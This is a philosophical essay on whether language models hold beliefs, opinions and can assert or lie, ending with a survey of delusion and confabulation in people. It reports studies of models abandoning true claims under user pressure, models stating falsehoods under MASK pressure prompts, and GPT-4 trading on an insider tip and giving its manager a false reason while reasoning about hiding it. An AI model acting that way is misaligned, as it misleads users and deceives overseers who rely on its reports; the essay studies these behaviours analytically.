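Each model first rejected the false statement. The user then challenged the model up to 20 times in one continuous conversation, without offering evidence about the particular fact. Sokol and colleagues sort the challenges into four kinds: questioning whether a system trained on data knows anything (epistemic pressure), appealing to trust and friendship (relational pressure), using the model's earlier admissions to extract larger ones (concession exploitation), and criticising how the model argues instead of what it says (meta-argumentative pressure). A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement, but not if it admitted uncertainty while still affirming the truth, or marked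 its answer as hypothetical.

They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each model had five fresh conversations about each proposition, and all sixteen backed down in at least one conversation.

The older models typically gave way within three to eight turns, and relational pressure was enough. Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted that Barcelona was the capital after the user presented trust as part of their friendship. Some of the newer models resisted relational pressure, pointing out the manipulation and keeping their answer even when the user threatened to leave. They gave way later, to epistemic and meta-argumentative pressure. Typically, they first conceded a general point about their knowledge, then applied it to facts, and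 finally withdrew the original claim.

According to Sokol and colleagues, none of the models that gave up the belief chose the obvious alternative of admitting that they couldn't answer the argument and keeping the belief anyway. G. E. Moore did this when he said that he was surer of having hands than of any premise a sceptic could use against him. It would have been reasonable here too. If being trained on data undermines a model's confidence in the shape of the Earth, it also undermines its confidence in everything else it learned that way, including what it learned about training. A model that accepts the argument but suspends judgement only about the shape of the Earth is applying the argument inconsistently.

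### What one failure is worth

Sokol and colleagues set out to discover whether a path to giving way exists, and one failure in five conversations was enough. Such a criterion is easy to meet. Suppose that a model had a 1% chance of slipping at each turn, independently of the others. Over five conversations of 20 turns, the chance of at least one slip would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Real turns are not independent, because each builds on the last. The five conversations weren't independent samples either, because a model's answers are nearly the same each time at temperature zero. The calculation still shows why we can infer little about how often a model would give way from the fact that it did so at least once. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that they measured no frequencies. They also tried further strategies when newer models held out, until one worked.

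Their paper describes the procedure inconsistently. According to the methods section, each conversation stopped as soon as the model gave way, but according to the main chart's caption, it ran for all 20 turns. This matters because only a conversation that continued could show a model returning to the truth by itself.

Counting suspended judgement together with endorsement makes the failures look more alike than they are. A student who can't refute Descartes may say in a seminar that she doesn't know whether the Earth is round, and still book a flight to Tokyo afterwards. David Hume wrote that his sceptical doubts vanished after a meal and a game of backgammon. One of the study's examples is even milder, since GPT-4o only called it "reasonable" to accept the user's claim about the Moon landing.

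Other answers went much further. In one conversation, GPT-4o said that the Earth is flat, that the sun circles overhead like a lamp, and that ships recede without dipping below the horizon. The model may have adopted a new belief and drawn out its consequences, or it may have been telling a story that it had stopped labelling as one. Asking it to calculate the shortest air route from Santiago to Sydney would help to show which. Similarly, a model that agrees that 2 + 2 = 5 but then adds up a restaurant bill correctly still relies on ordinary arithmetic.

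The study had no human participants, so it can't show that people would have done better. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s are a rough guide. Participants said which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. On these trials, participants followed the actors about a third of the time, and about three quarters of them did so at least once. If one failure were enough to rule out a belief, most participants would not count as believing what they saw. Yet many told Asch afterwards that they had known the right answer and hadn't wanted to stand out. The comparison is limited because Asch's participants heard real people disagree with them about something in front of them all, which is some evidence of a mistake.

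The results support Sokol and colleagues' narrower conclusion that, under these conditions, models defended the tested commitments as they would contested claims, for as long as they had a reply, rather than holding them as fixed points. Sokol and colleagues don't conclude that models have no core beliefs at all.

### Agreeable models and incoherent people

Relational pressure works through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. Sokol and colleagues cite earlier work by Sharma and colleagues as finding that sycophancy was pervasive in models trained on human feedback, probably because the people who rated answers preferred agreeable ones. If so, training rewarded these models for treating a user's displeasure as evidence. Developers have since tried to train models out of sycophancy, as OpenAI reports doing for GPT-5. This may be why the newer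 models resisted appeals to friendship, though the study can't establish the cause.

Resistance installed in this way can be more than a trained habit, since people also learn not to give in too easily. Sokol and colleagues accept that a commitment from post-training could be as central as any other, provided it generalises. A model that stands by Madrid only against the appeals it met in training has learned to recognise those appeals. If it also resists new ones, about facts that nobody trained it to defend, its confidence in the facts is a better explanation.

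Sycophancy is instability under pressure, but degrees of belief can also be inconsistent without pressure. A coherent believer has credences in "Madrid is the capital" and "Madrid is not the capital" that add up to 1, and never gives "Madrid is the capital and has a metro" a higher credence than "Madrid is the capital". When it learns something, it changes its credences by the right amount, as in the calculation about Tom. Wilie and colleagues (2024), cited by Sokol and colleagues, found that even large models of the time performed near chance on tasks that required them to revise conclusions given new information. The models sometimes changed an answer too readily and sometimes failed to change it when they should have.

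People break these rules too. In a 1983 study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been concerned about discrimination as a student. 85% of them said that "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" was more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", although the first can't be true without the second. In a 1981 study, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. 72% chose the cautious programme when told it would save 200 people, but only 22% chose it when told that 400 people would die.

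People are incoherent in this way too, and they still have beliefs, so incoherence like this doesn't show that a system has none. It shows that an exact credence is an idealisation for both people and models. But human inconsistency is selective. Rewording the disease problem changes which risk people prefer to take, but not how many lives they think are in danger, and few people would name a different capital because someone rephrased the question. Inconsistent probabilities for a difficult forecast are therefore weaker evidence against a model having beliefs than inconsistent answers about facts it has had every opportunity to learn.

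### How much instability is too much

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Spain in 100 new conversations and follows each answer with "Are you sure?" If the model answers "Madrid" every time and almost never changes its answer, its instances believe that Madrid is the capital, even if a determined user can talk some of them out of it in twenty messages. A person can also believe something that a skilled interrogator could make him doubt. If half of the instances switch to another city when questioned, they are in-between cases at best, because they say what a believer would say but lack the resistance that would make the belief useful. If the first answers vary between Madrid, Barcelona and Lisbon and nothing explains the difference, the model as a whole has no belief about the capital. A single instance might still have one if it used its answer consistently for the rest of the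 conversation.

No exact percentage marks the start of belief, just as no exact height makes a man tall. The threshold also depends on what the user needs. A model that says "Madrid" whenever it is asked politely is reliable enough for someone playing a quiz, but not for a company that uses it to book travel for argumentative customers.

Showing that a model had no beliefs at all would take far more. Davidson held that an interpreter can find an error only against a background of agreement. Each failure that Sokol and colleagues observed occurred against such a background, because the models still understood the user, followed the argument and drew consequences from what they had conceded.

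Instability would rule out belief altogether only if it affected that background too. This happens when a model's temperature is set so high that its words stop forming sentences, and no assumption about what the system believes helps anyone predict the next word. A model that answers questions about Spain sensibly for nineteen messages and gives in at the twentieth is far from that condition.

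## Opinions, assertion and sincerity

If a user keeps disputing a model's answer about the capital of Spain and the model gives in at the twentieth message, it may have changed its belief or only what it says. We usually distinguish the two in people, since a guest can praise a dinner he thinks is dreadful. Whether a language model can also say something it doesn't believe depends on what it takes to hold an opinion, to assert something and to be sincere.

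### Betting on a sentence

Dennett's essay "How to Change Your Mind", in *Brainstorms* (1978), distinguishes opinions from beliefs. A dog waiting at the door may believe that its owner is coming home, but it has no opinion on the matter, because an opinion is a commitment to the truth of a sentence and dogs do not use sentences. Dennett built on Ronald de Sousa, who argued in 1971 that people have fluctuating degrees of confidence and sometimes also bet outright that a proposition is true. You might be 80% confident on Monday that a colleague took your umbrella, and 70% confident on Tuesday. Once you conclude "He took it", you have an opinion that you can defend or withdraw. The dog's beliefs change when a stranger walks in, but it has no opinion to withdraw.

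Dennett's example comes from Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, in which a character reads in a newspaper that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, a town in Ukraine. Dennett never forgot the sentence and would bet on it in a quiz, though without much conviction. Someone could hold this opinion while hardly knowing who Balzac was.

Opinions can also conflict with beliefs. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* describes visitors to a glass bridge over the Grand Canyon. A typical visitor knows how strong the glass is and sincerely says she is in no danger, but the rest of her behaviour suggests she believes the opposite.

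L. Jonathan Cohen drew a related contrast in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when you consider it, which is not something you choose. To accept something is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent and argue on that basis while privately believing him guilty. Acceptance, unlike belief, doesn't come in degrees. Someone who accepts two premises is also committed to whatever she sees follows from them, even if she doesn't yet feel that it is true. Cohen asked whether jurors should declare in their verdict what they believe or what they accept, and whether we should presume that assertions express belief at all.

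| | Does it need words? | Can you decide on it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | No | No | A dog takes it that someone is at the door |
| Acceptance | Usually | Yes | A lawyer argues from her client's innocence |
| Opinion | Yes | Largely | A quiz contestant settles on "Berdychiv" |
| Assertion | Yes | Yes | You tell a friend the capital of Spain, and she relies on it |

Language models do something very like accepting. If a user tells a model to assume that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, it will immediately reason from that premise and drop it when told to. The model's beliefs need not change, just as a lawyer can take on a new client without revising her view of the last one.

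### The reverse of a dog

A dog may have beliefs without opinions, and a language model might be the opposite case. It has more sentences to work with than any person and could sort them into true and false, perhaps without having any beliefs.

*What is Belief?* contains an objection to defining belief as assent to a sentence, and the objection also applies to this idea. Assent has to be sincere, since anyone can say yes to anything, and to assent sincerely is to believe that the sentence is true. If so, nobody can hold opinions without any beliefs. But the belief might be only about the sentence. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, gives the example of "Quarks have half-integer spin". He could explain it only in the vaguest terms, but he thinks it expresses a truth and would produce it if asked for a fact about quarks. A model could conceivably be in this position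 on every subject, with beliefs about which sentences are true but none about quarks or Spain.

Frankish thinks the comparison with opinions is illuminating but limited. People use the sentences they endorse to guide their actions. If he accepts that he should avoid monosodium glutamate, and that a certain brand of crackers contains it, he avoids the crackers. He calls such a commitment a superbelief, and holds that having one consists in a more basic belief that one has committed oneself to using the sentence as a premise. He compares a language model to a penthouse without the lower floors, because it has the machinery for explicit reasoning but lacks the older, wordless abilities people use to choose premises and decide what to do with the conclusions.

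Yet Frankish does credit models with beliefs. He adopts Dennett's intentional stance because it is the approach most favourable to the models, and he tested it by asking a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT about Balzac's wedding. The model answered that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, that he was therefore not in Rome that day, and that the bride was in Berdychiv too. When told that Sally wanted to visit the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married, it directed her to Berdychiv. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married there. In another trial it named Paris, so the belief was not very stable.

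Frankish denies that models assert anything. People speak because they want to inform, warn or persuade. The intentional stance attributes to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and a language model has no needs that informing anyone would satisfy. Frankish therefore attributes to it only the desire to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player receives text and has to reply as a cooperative speaker would, with answers that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On his account, the model says "Berdychiv" because it wants to make a good move and believes that this is one.

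The lack of needs can't by itself rule out a desire to inform, because a chess computer has no needs either, and Frankish still grants it a desire to play chess on the grounds that this helps to predict its moves. His remaining reason is parsimony, since one desire predicts everything the model writes. We attribute more desires to people, he says, because their talk is connected to many other things they do. That was a fair contrast with the chatbots he was discussing. But an agent that looks up trains to Madrid, buys a ticket and rebooks after a cancellation does more than talk, and "it wants to get the user to Madrid" may predict its behaviour better than "it wants to reply cooperatively". Frankish could extend the game to include buying tickets, but the more activities the game includes, the less playing it differs from acting for a purpose.

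A language model could have opinions about sentences without having beliefs about the world, but that description fits poorly when a system uses "Madrid is the capital of Spain" to choose a train.

### A machine that cannot lie

Bernard Williams's essay *Deciding to believe* (in *Problems of the Self*, 1973) describes a machine whose words always match its inner state. The essay is concerned with plain factual beliefs, such as the belief that it is raining, and is best known for arguing that nobody can believe something at will. If someone could acquire a belief whether or not it was true, and knew this, they could hardly regard it as something they took to be true. Accepting a premise raises no such difficulty, which is one reason to distinguish acceptance from belief.

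Williams began with five characteristics of belief, which the course handout *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011) sets out:

1. Beliefs aim at truth.
2. The most straightforward way to express a belief is to assert it.
3. Someone can believe a thing without asserting it, and assert it without believing it.
4. Beliefs can be based on evidence.
5. Beliefs, together with desires, explain what people do.

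Williams's machine gathers information and prints out its conclusions. Its states have the first, second and fourth characteristics but lack the third, because the machine has no will and so cannot choose to be insincere. Williams was willing to say that it had something like knowledge, but not that it had beliefs. *Do AIs have beliefs?* (Vogt, 2024) explains that he called its states B-states instead. He did think that animals had beliefs in a "somewhat impoverished sense", even though they can't assert anything.

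It isn't obvious that a believer must be able to lie. A man whose brain injury made him blurt out everything he thought couldn't lie, but he would still believe what he said. Williams could reply that the man can still act on his beliefs in other ways, whereas the machine only prints. In that case the machine's real deficiency is that it has no aims, and its inability to lie is a result of that.

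Unlike the machine, a language model that would otherwise answer a geography question with "Madrid" can say "Lisbon" when a user asks for a false answer. This is no more insincere than an actor's lines, because the user knows what he asked for. A model would come closer to insincerity if it said one thing when nothing was at stake and another when it had a reason to mislead someone.

### What models say under pressure

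*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for such cases. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending that someone else believe the statement. To measure this, it treats the answer a model gives when nothing is pushing it to lie as the model's belief, provided that the model answers related questions consistently.

The benchmark contains 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer, such as "the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%" (it was 11.4%). A pressure prompt then makes the truth inconvenient. An invented example is a request to write a press statement for a government that claims to have abolished poverty. In separate conversations, the researchers ask the model neutrally about the same proposition three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. Another language model reads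 all the answers and records which version of the proposition each one supports. The researchers count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts an answer the model gave consistently when asked neutrally. When they checked 150 examples by hand, their verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all now old. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. None of the leading models for which they report full results was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. In the rest, the models lied, evaded the question, refused to answer or had no consistent belief. Evasion doesn't count as lying, so a model can get a good honesty score by evading questions.

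Accuracy rose with the computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty scores fell (−0.60). Part of the fall may come from the scoring, because a model can contradict a belief only if it holds one consistently, and larger models did so more often. Not all later models improved. xAI reported a MASK dishonesty rate of 43% for Grok 4 in August 2025 and 49% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 that November.

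These results show that Williams's third characteristic holds of language models, at least in their outputs. The same model's outputs will give the poverty rate as 11.4% in one conversation and contradict that figure in another. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that might have changed the model's belief, so the second conversation contained no new evidence. It is less clear whether the false statements are lies, for two reasons.

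One is that the researchers built an intention to mislead into the situations, by choosing tasks whose output someone could plausibly use to deceive, instead of testing for it. A model that drafts a false press statement for a government may be acting as a ghostwriter, and we'd normally say that the government lied and the ghostwriter helped. In Frankish's terms, the prompt has changed the rules of the chat game. Adding one instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2% and 8.8%, which fits this reading.

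The other reason concerns belief. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which also uses the benchmark, lists its six kinds of pressure prompt. In one kind, the system prompt privately gives the model certain facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. These cases have no neutral questions because the facts are already in the prompt. When the model contradicts these facts, it is contradicting text it has just read, which is closer to something it accepts than to a lasting belief.

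After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, Ren and colleagues checked their interpretation by taking the model out of its role and asking whether its answer had been honest. Excluding evasions, its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases. This supports the claim that the model can tell which of its statements were false. It is weaker evidence that the model knew it was lying at the time, because another model reading the same transcript could probably have identified the false statements too.

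Cases where nobody asked for a falsehood are better evidence of insincerity. In a 2023 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio under pressure to make money. It often traded on an illegal insider tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. The false report served a purpose that depended on what the manager would believe, and the model referred in its written reasoning to the need to hide the tip. On an interpretationist account, if explaining this behaviour requires attributing to the model a belief about the tip and an aim of concealing it, then the model has more than a B-state, and evidence that models lie is also evidence that they have beliefs.

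### Who answers for the answer

People who assert something become answerable for it, whether they are lying or honest. Robert Brandom made this the core of assertion in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Someone who asserts a claim commits herself to defending it if challenged and to accepting its consequences. She also entitles her listeners to rely on it and to refer challenges back to her. If you tell Ana that the Spanish parliament sits in Madrid and she tells Tom, Tom can ask Ana how she knows, and Ana can send him to you.

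Within a conversation, a chat system can do much of what is expected of someone making an assertion. It can defend the claim that Madrid is Spain's capital by citing the Spanish constitution, accept what follows from a claim, and withdraw one that turns out to be false. But someone who challenges an answer three weeks later in a new conversation will be questioning an instance that never gave it. That instance may defend the answer or disown it. Showing it the transcript or giving it a memory partly solves this problem. The system would still have nothing to lose by being wrong, whereas a person who is often wrong loses other people's trust and sometimes their job.

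The company behind a chatbot can be held liable for the chatbot's errors. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt because its chatbot had told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But in 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after the radio host Mark Walters sued because ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled this way partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim.

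Vogt sets out an argument for holding the system itself responsible. A developer is responsible for the overall design but can't predict each output, so some responsibility is left over. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap in 2004. The argument concludes that the remaining responsibility might belong to the AI. Vogt doubts this conclusion, since we can't assign responsibility to something just because we need somebody to blame. The system may have caused the output without anyone being responsible for that particular sentence.

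The gap is also narrower than the argument implies. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite she couldn't predict, even though the dog did the biting. Likewise, a company may have to compensate people for false outputs without having asserted them. Air Canada may have asserted its refund rules by proxy, but OpenAI has put forward no view about where Balzac married, so perhaps nobody asserts that it was in Berdychiv when ChatGPT says so.

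Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that we treat the chatbot as a speaker in a game of make-believe. He connects this to how people learn from scientific instruments. A thermometer makes no assertion when it shows 20 degrees, but people who know how reliable it is can still learn the temperature from it. It is sensible to treat a chatbot's answers about capital cities the same way. This approach suits opinions less well, because there is no corresponding fact for the chatbot to get right.

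### Asking a model about politics

MASK excludes questions whose answers are subjective or widely debated, so it can't show whether models have political or moral opinions. Researchers have mostly studied those opinions with questionnaires.

For "Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" (2023), Santurkar and colleagues gave models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and compared the probabilities of the models' answers with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models' answers differed from the general population's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other. Models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal and well-educated people, and one of them gave over 99% of its probability to approving of President Biden. No population is that unanimous, but one person might always give the same answer,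 so we'd expect this result if the model had an opinion. We'd also expect it if post-training had simply made one answer letter much more likely than the others.

Röttger and colleagues examined the use of the Political Compass Test on language models in "Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?" (2024). The test asks respondents to agree or disagree, strongly or mildly, with 62 statements, and it has no neutral option. Most studies that used it instructed the models to pick an option. Without that instruction, models often declined to choose. Their answers also varied with the exact wording of the instruction and changed when they could write freely. A forced choice can therefore make a model appear to have an opinion, as it would with a person who had never thought about the subject.

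Other details of the question matter too:

- **Order.** Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier ran over 167,000 simulated interviews with nine models in 2025. All nine favoured whichever option came last. Larger models were generally steadier, but paraphrases still affected all of them.
- **Wording.** Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave models moral dilemmas in which "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant doing nothing. Most of the models leaned towards "no" either way, so rewording a question could reverse their advice.
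- **Language.** Buyl and colleagues had models describe political figures in English and in Chinese in 2024, and the same model often judged the same person differently in the two languages.

*A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a short dialogue about whether researchers may speak of a model's beliefs, points out that people's reported beliefs also depend on how one asks. In 1940, 62% of Americans told pollsters that the United States should not *allow* public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a similar group said that it should *forbid* them. We conclude that a single question measured their opinions about free speech badly, not that they had no opinions.

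Researchers have responded by asking many more questions. For IssueBench (2025), Röttger and colleagues combined 212 political issues and 3,900 writing requests from real conversations, such as requests for a blog post, into 2.49 million prompts. The models showed persistent slants on many issues, and these slants were similar across models. On a subset of the issues, all the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. In an earlier study of about 8,000 questions, Moore and colleagues (2024) also found large models fairly consistent across paraphrases, formats and four languages, though they were more consistent on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia.

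These findings are compatible with the evidence that models' answers are unstable. A model may lean one way on average over thousands of prompts even if the order of the options decides any one answer. But a lean in how a model writes blog posts is not an opinion in Dennett's sense, because the model has not put it into a sentence and committed itself to that sentence. It is more like what a dispositionalist would call a belief, or like the visitor's unease on the glass bridge.

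### "I have no opinions"

When asked directly about abortion or immigration, many chat systems answer that, as an AI, they have no personal opinions. Developers have trained systems to say this, so it is not necessarily a first-hand report. DeepMind's rules for Sparrow, a chatbot it described in 2022, forbade it from claiming preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs, and DeepMind trained it using human raters' judgements of whether it had broken the rules. A test of political bias that OpenAI published in October 2025 counts it as a fault if ChatGPT presents a political view as its own.

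Suppose training makes a model write "I have no opinions" in 95% of conversations about abortion. If it would do so equally often whether or not it had a view, the reply doesn't change the probability that it has one.

A model may say it has opinions because its training data is full of people who say "I think" and go on to explain what they think. A base model will continue a passage by a socialist or a libertarian with equal ease. Developers can also train a model to say it has opinions. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks the model to refrain from volunteering views on hot-button issues, as a civil servant might. If a user asks directly, Claude may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. Two companies could train the same network to give opposite answers about whether it has opinions.

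Answers that a model was not specifically trained to give would be better evidence. To test whether a model holds the view that capital punishment is wrong, a researcher could check whether it favours that view in different languages, with the options reversed, and in both free and forced-choice answers. She could then give it tasks that never ask for a view, such as summarising a murder trial or choosing readings for a course, and see whether the same view predicts what it does. She would vary the user's politics to rule out a habit of agreeing with users. She could also train one copy of the model to deny having opinions and another to claim them, and compare their work on these tasks. If the copies behaved alike, what they said about having opinions would have no bearing on how they did the tasks.

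An opinion requires more than a stable attitude. The model should also be able to state the view, give reasons for it, and change it if a user refutes those reasons, but not if the user only disapproves. It should accept what the view implies, even when that is awkward. If it opposes capital punishment because courts make irreversible mistakes, it should address cases where guilt is beyond doubt. A model that did all this throughout a conversation would have an opinion for that long, whatever it had learned to say about itself.

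A model might also pass the first set of tests and fail the second. Its summaries and reading lists would consistently favour one side, but it would disown the view whenever a user pointed this out. It would then be in the same position as the dog, with something like a belief about capital punishment but no opinion on it.

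## Delusion, hallucination and confabulation in people

Psychiatrists mean more by "delusion" than a false belief that somebody won't give up. A dog may wait at the door every evening for an owner who died a year ago. If it believes he is coming home, its belief is false and a year of disappointment hasn't changed it, but nobody would diagnose a delusion. Psychiatrists have found it hard to define what else a delusion requires.

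### What the manual requires

Psychiatrists in many countries use the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The glossary of the fourth edition, from 1994, defines a delusion as a "false belief based on incorrect inference about external reality". The person must hold the belief firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes. The belief must also be unusual in the person's culture, so articles of religious faith don't count.

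Imperfect Cognitions' *Delusions in DSM 5* (2013) compares this definition with a new description in the fifth edition, DSM-5, where delusions are "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The new description doesn't require delusions to be false or to come from an inference. Palo Alto University's *What is Delusional Disorder?*, which draws on the 2022 text revision (DSM-5-TR), also describes them as fixed beliefs. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009), the DSM-5 glossary still has the old definition.

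The psychologist Max Coltheart had found other faults in the older wording. Some patients say "I have no bodily organs", which isn't a claim about external reality, and it isn't obvious that every delusion comes from an inference.

### A true belief, a shared one and a stubborn one

A delusion can be true by luck. *Construct representation and definitions in psychopathology* gives the example of someone who takes every trivial event as proof that the authorities are secretly watching him, and who happens to be right. Under the older definition he isn't deluded, but he would become deluded the day the surveillance stopped, even though nothing about him had changed. The newer description avoids this odd result.

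Parsapoor and Sayyah (2026), in *When Delusion Becomes Reality*, report a case that is harder to judge. Ms A, a 42-year-old woman, was certain that her husband was unfaithful, and pointed to unexplained expenses and changes in his routine, but he denied it. Over six years, several psychiatrists treated her for delusional jealousy, first with three antipsychotic drugs, which had no effect, and then with electroconvulsive therapy. After the first session, her husband confessed to an affair of more than five years and a secret second marriage. Parsapoor and Sayyah criticise the diagnosis but argue that she may still have been deluded, because she read too much into minor clues. However, unexplained expenses are a common sign of an affair. A simpler reading is that she was right for fairly good reasons, which would make her case a misdiagnosis rather than a delusion that happened to be true.

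A shared religious conviction can be as fixed as any delusion. The older definition excludes such convictions through its clause about culture, but the newer description alone does not. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports the objection that the clause has no theoretical basis, since it is unclear why a belief should stop being a delusion because other people share it. The clause also rules out group delusions by definition. It has some justification, though, because people normally learn most of what they believe from those around them, so the members of a community that shares a belief probably acquired it in a normal way, whether or not it is true. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* describes a separate category, the overvalued idea, for a rigid and consuming belief that a person's culture or subculture shares.

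An ordinary stubborn error is a harder case for these definitions. Suppose a man has told his brother that Sydney is the capital of Australia. When his brother produces an atlas, he says it is out of date, and when his brother finds a government website, he says it must contain a mistake. His belief is false, he holds it against obvious proof and general opinion, and no culture teaches it. It meets the older definition almost exactly, and the newer one too if he never changes his mind, but he is only being stubborn. DSM-5 acknowledges that clinicians sometimes find it difficult to tell a delusion from a strongly held idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes such definitions as useful for diagnosis and research, but expresses doubt that they can supply necessary and sufficient conditions.

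### Capgras and Cotard

Someone with the Capgras delusion believes that a lookalike impostor has replaced a person they know. *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* (Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues, 2019) describes 34 cases found in the records of a London mental health service. In 30 cases, the patient thought an impostor had replaced a partner or relative. Seven involved other people, such as friends, neighbours and, in one case, the population of Great Britain. Fourteen patients thought the impostor meant harm and six were verbally hostile, but the records contained no reports of physical violence.

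Someone with the Cotard delusion believes they are dead or have no body. One patient, LU, insisted in tears that she had died around the time she entered hospital, perhaps of flu, and was anxious to know whether the hospital was heaven.

### Perceiving, remembering and believing

A hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. A former patient quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia smelled blood and decaying matter in classrooms where there was none. Her conclusion that other people were putting "loud thoughts" into her head to ruin her life was a delusion. Hallucinations and delusions often occur together, but either can occur alone. Some people who lose their sight see faces or patterns but know that nothing is there. The woman who thought she found a man's love messages in car licence plates had a delusion, but she saw the plates correctly.

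A confabulation is a false account that the speaker gives without knowing it is false. Many cases involve memory. A patient with severe amnesia who has spent weeks in hospital may tell a visitor about a meeting he believes he remembers attending yesterday. Other cases involve the speaker's own body. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran described FD, a woman whose left side was paralysed after a stroke. When he asked whether she could clap, she said she could. According to *Pathologies of hyperfamiliarity in dreams, delusions and déjà vu*, a person who confabulates adopts a story because it fits their experience, even if it conflicts with other things they know, and can often reason normally about other subjects.

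| | What goes wrong | What it presupposes | Could the person know at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | An experience has no object | Perception | Yes |
| Confabulation | A sincere account is false | Memory, or some other awareness that the account claims to report | No |
| Delusion | A conviction doesn't yield to evidence | Belief, on the usual view | Not while fully convinced |

The boundary between delusion and confabulation is not sharp. An amnesic's confabulation may have changed by the next visit, whereas a delusion can last for years. But people often confabulate to defend a delusion. FD's conviction that her arm worked is usually classed as a delusion, and her claim that she could clap was a confabulation that supported it.

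### Whether delusions are beliefs

Both of the manual's wordings make delusions beliefs, and most psychologists and psychiatrists agree. Bortolotti and Miyazono (2015), in *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, set out a common argument against this:

- Beliefs guide action.
- Delusions do not guide action.
- Therefore delusions are not beliefs.

Some patients fit the second premise well. A man says the nurses want to poison him but eats the food they bring. A man with Capgras may flirt with the supposed impostor and make no attempt to find his wife.

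Other patients act on their delusions even when this seriously harms them. One man thought he had a second head, which belonged to his wife's gynaecologist. He attacked it with an axe, then tried to shoot it off, and was hospitalised with gunshot wounds. People with Cotard delusion have stopped eating because they thought they were dead. Bortolotti (2011), in *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions*, adds that people who feel persecuted may move house repeatedly to escape their enemies. When patients fail to act, she thinks other factors often explain it, such as the loss of motivation that schizophrenia and depression can cause. This is plausible for a woman who says she is the queen and stays in bed, but less so for the man who eats the hospital food, because leaving it would take no effort.

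The argument from evidence has the same form. Beliefs respond to evidence and delusions don't, so delusions are not beliefs. In one case that Bortolotti and Miyazono describe, a woman telephoned the man she thought was in love with her. He told her he wasn't and could barely remember her, but she went on believing that he meant to propose. Bortolotti's main reply is that the argument applies a double standard. We don't deny that a bigot believes his prejudices, or that a scientist believes the theory she defends against every awkward result. Delusions can also be less fixed than their definition suggests. Some patients gradually give them up in therapy, and one described designing a "four-step system" to question and replace them.

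The philosopher Carolina Flores argues that people with delusions have the capacity to respond rationally to evidence, but that strange experiences or strong motives mask it. They avoid evidence against their delusions or explain it away, which suggests that they are sensitive to it. Noordhof, in *Delusion and Non-Doxasticism*, objects that a persistent obstacle can remove a capacity instead of masking it. A runner whose injury makes her stop before two miles can still run, but she can't currently run two miles. A later recovery also doesn't prove that the patient had the capacity all along, just as hitting the bullseye once by luck doesn't prove that someone has the ability to hit it.

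Defenders of one theory of belief, which they trace to Spinoza, hold that people believe a claim as soon as they understand it, and that rejecting it takes further effort. On this theory, delusions would easily count as beliefs. In a 1993 experiment by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, participants read about crimes, with false statements printed in red, and chose prison sentences. Participants who also had to watch for a digit on the screen chose 11 years when the false statements made the crime sound worse and 5 when they made it sound milder. Participants without this distraction chose 7 and 6 years. Noordhof replies that we may trust what people tell us unless we notice that it is false, and distraction makes us worse at noticing. A man with Capgras also isn't distracted all day, since he has the odd experience only when he sees his wife.

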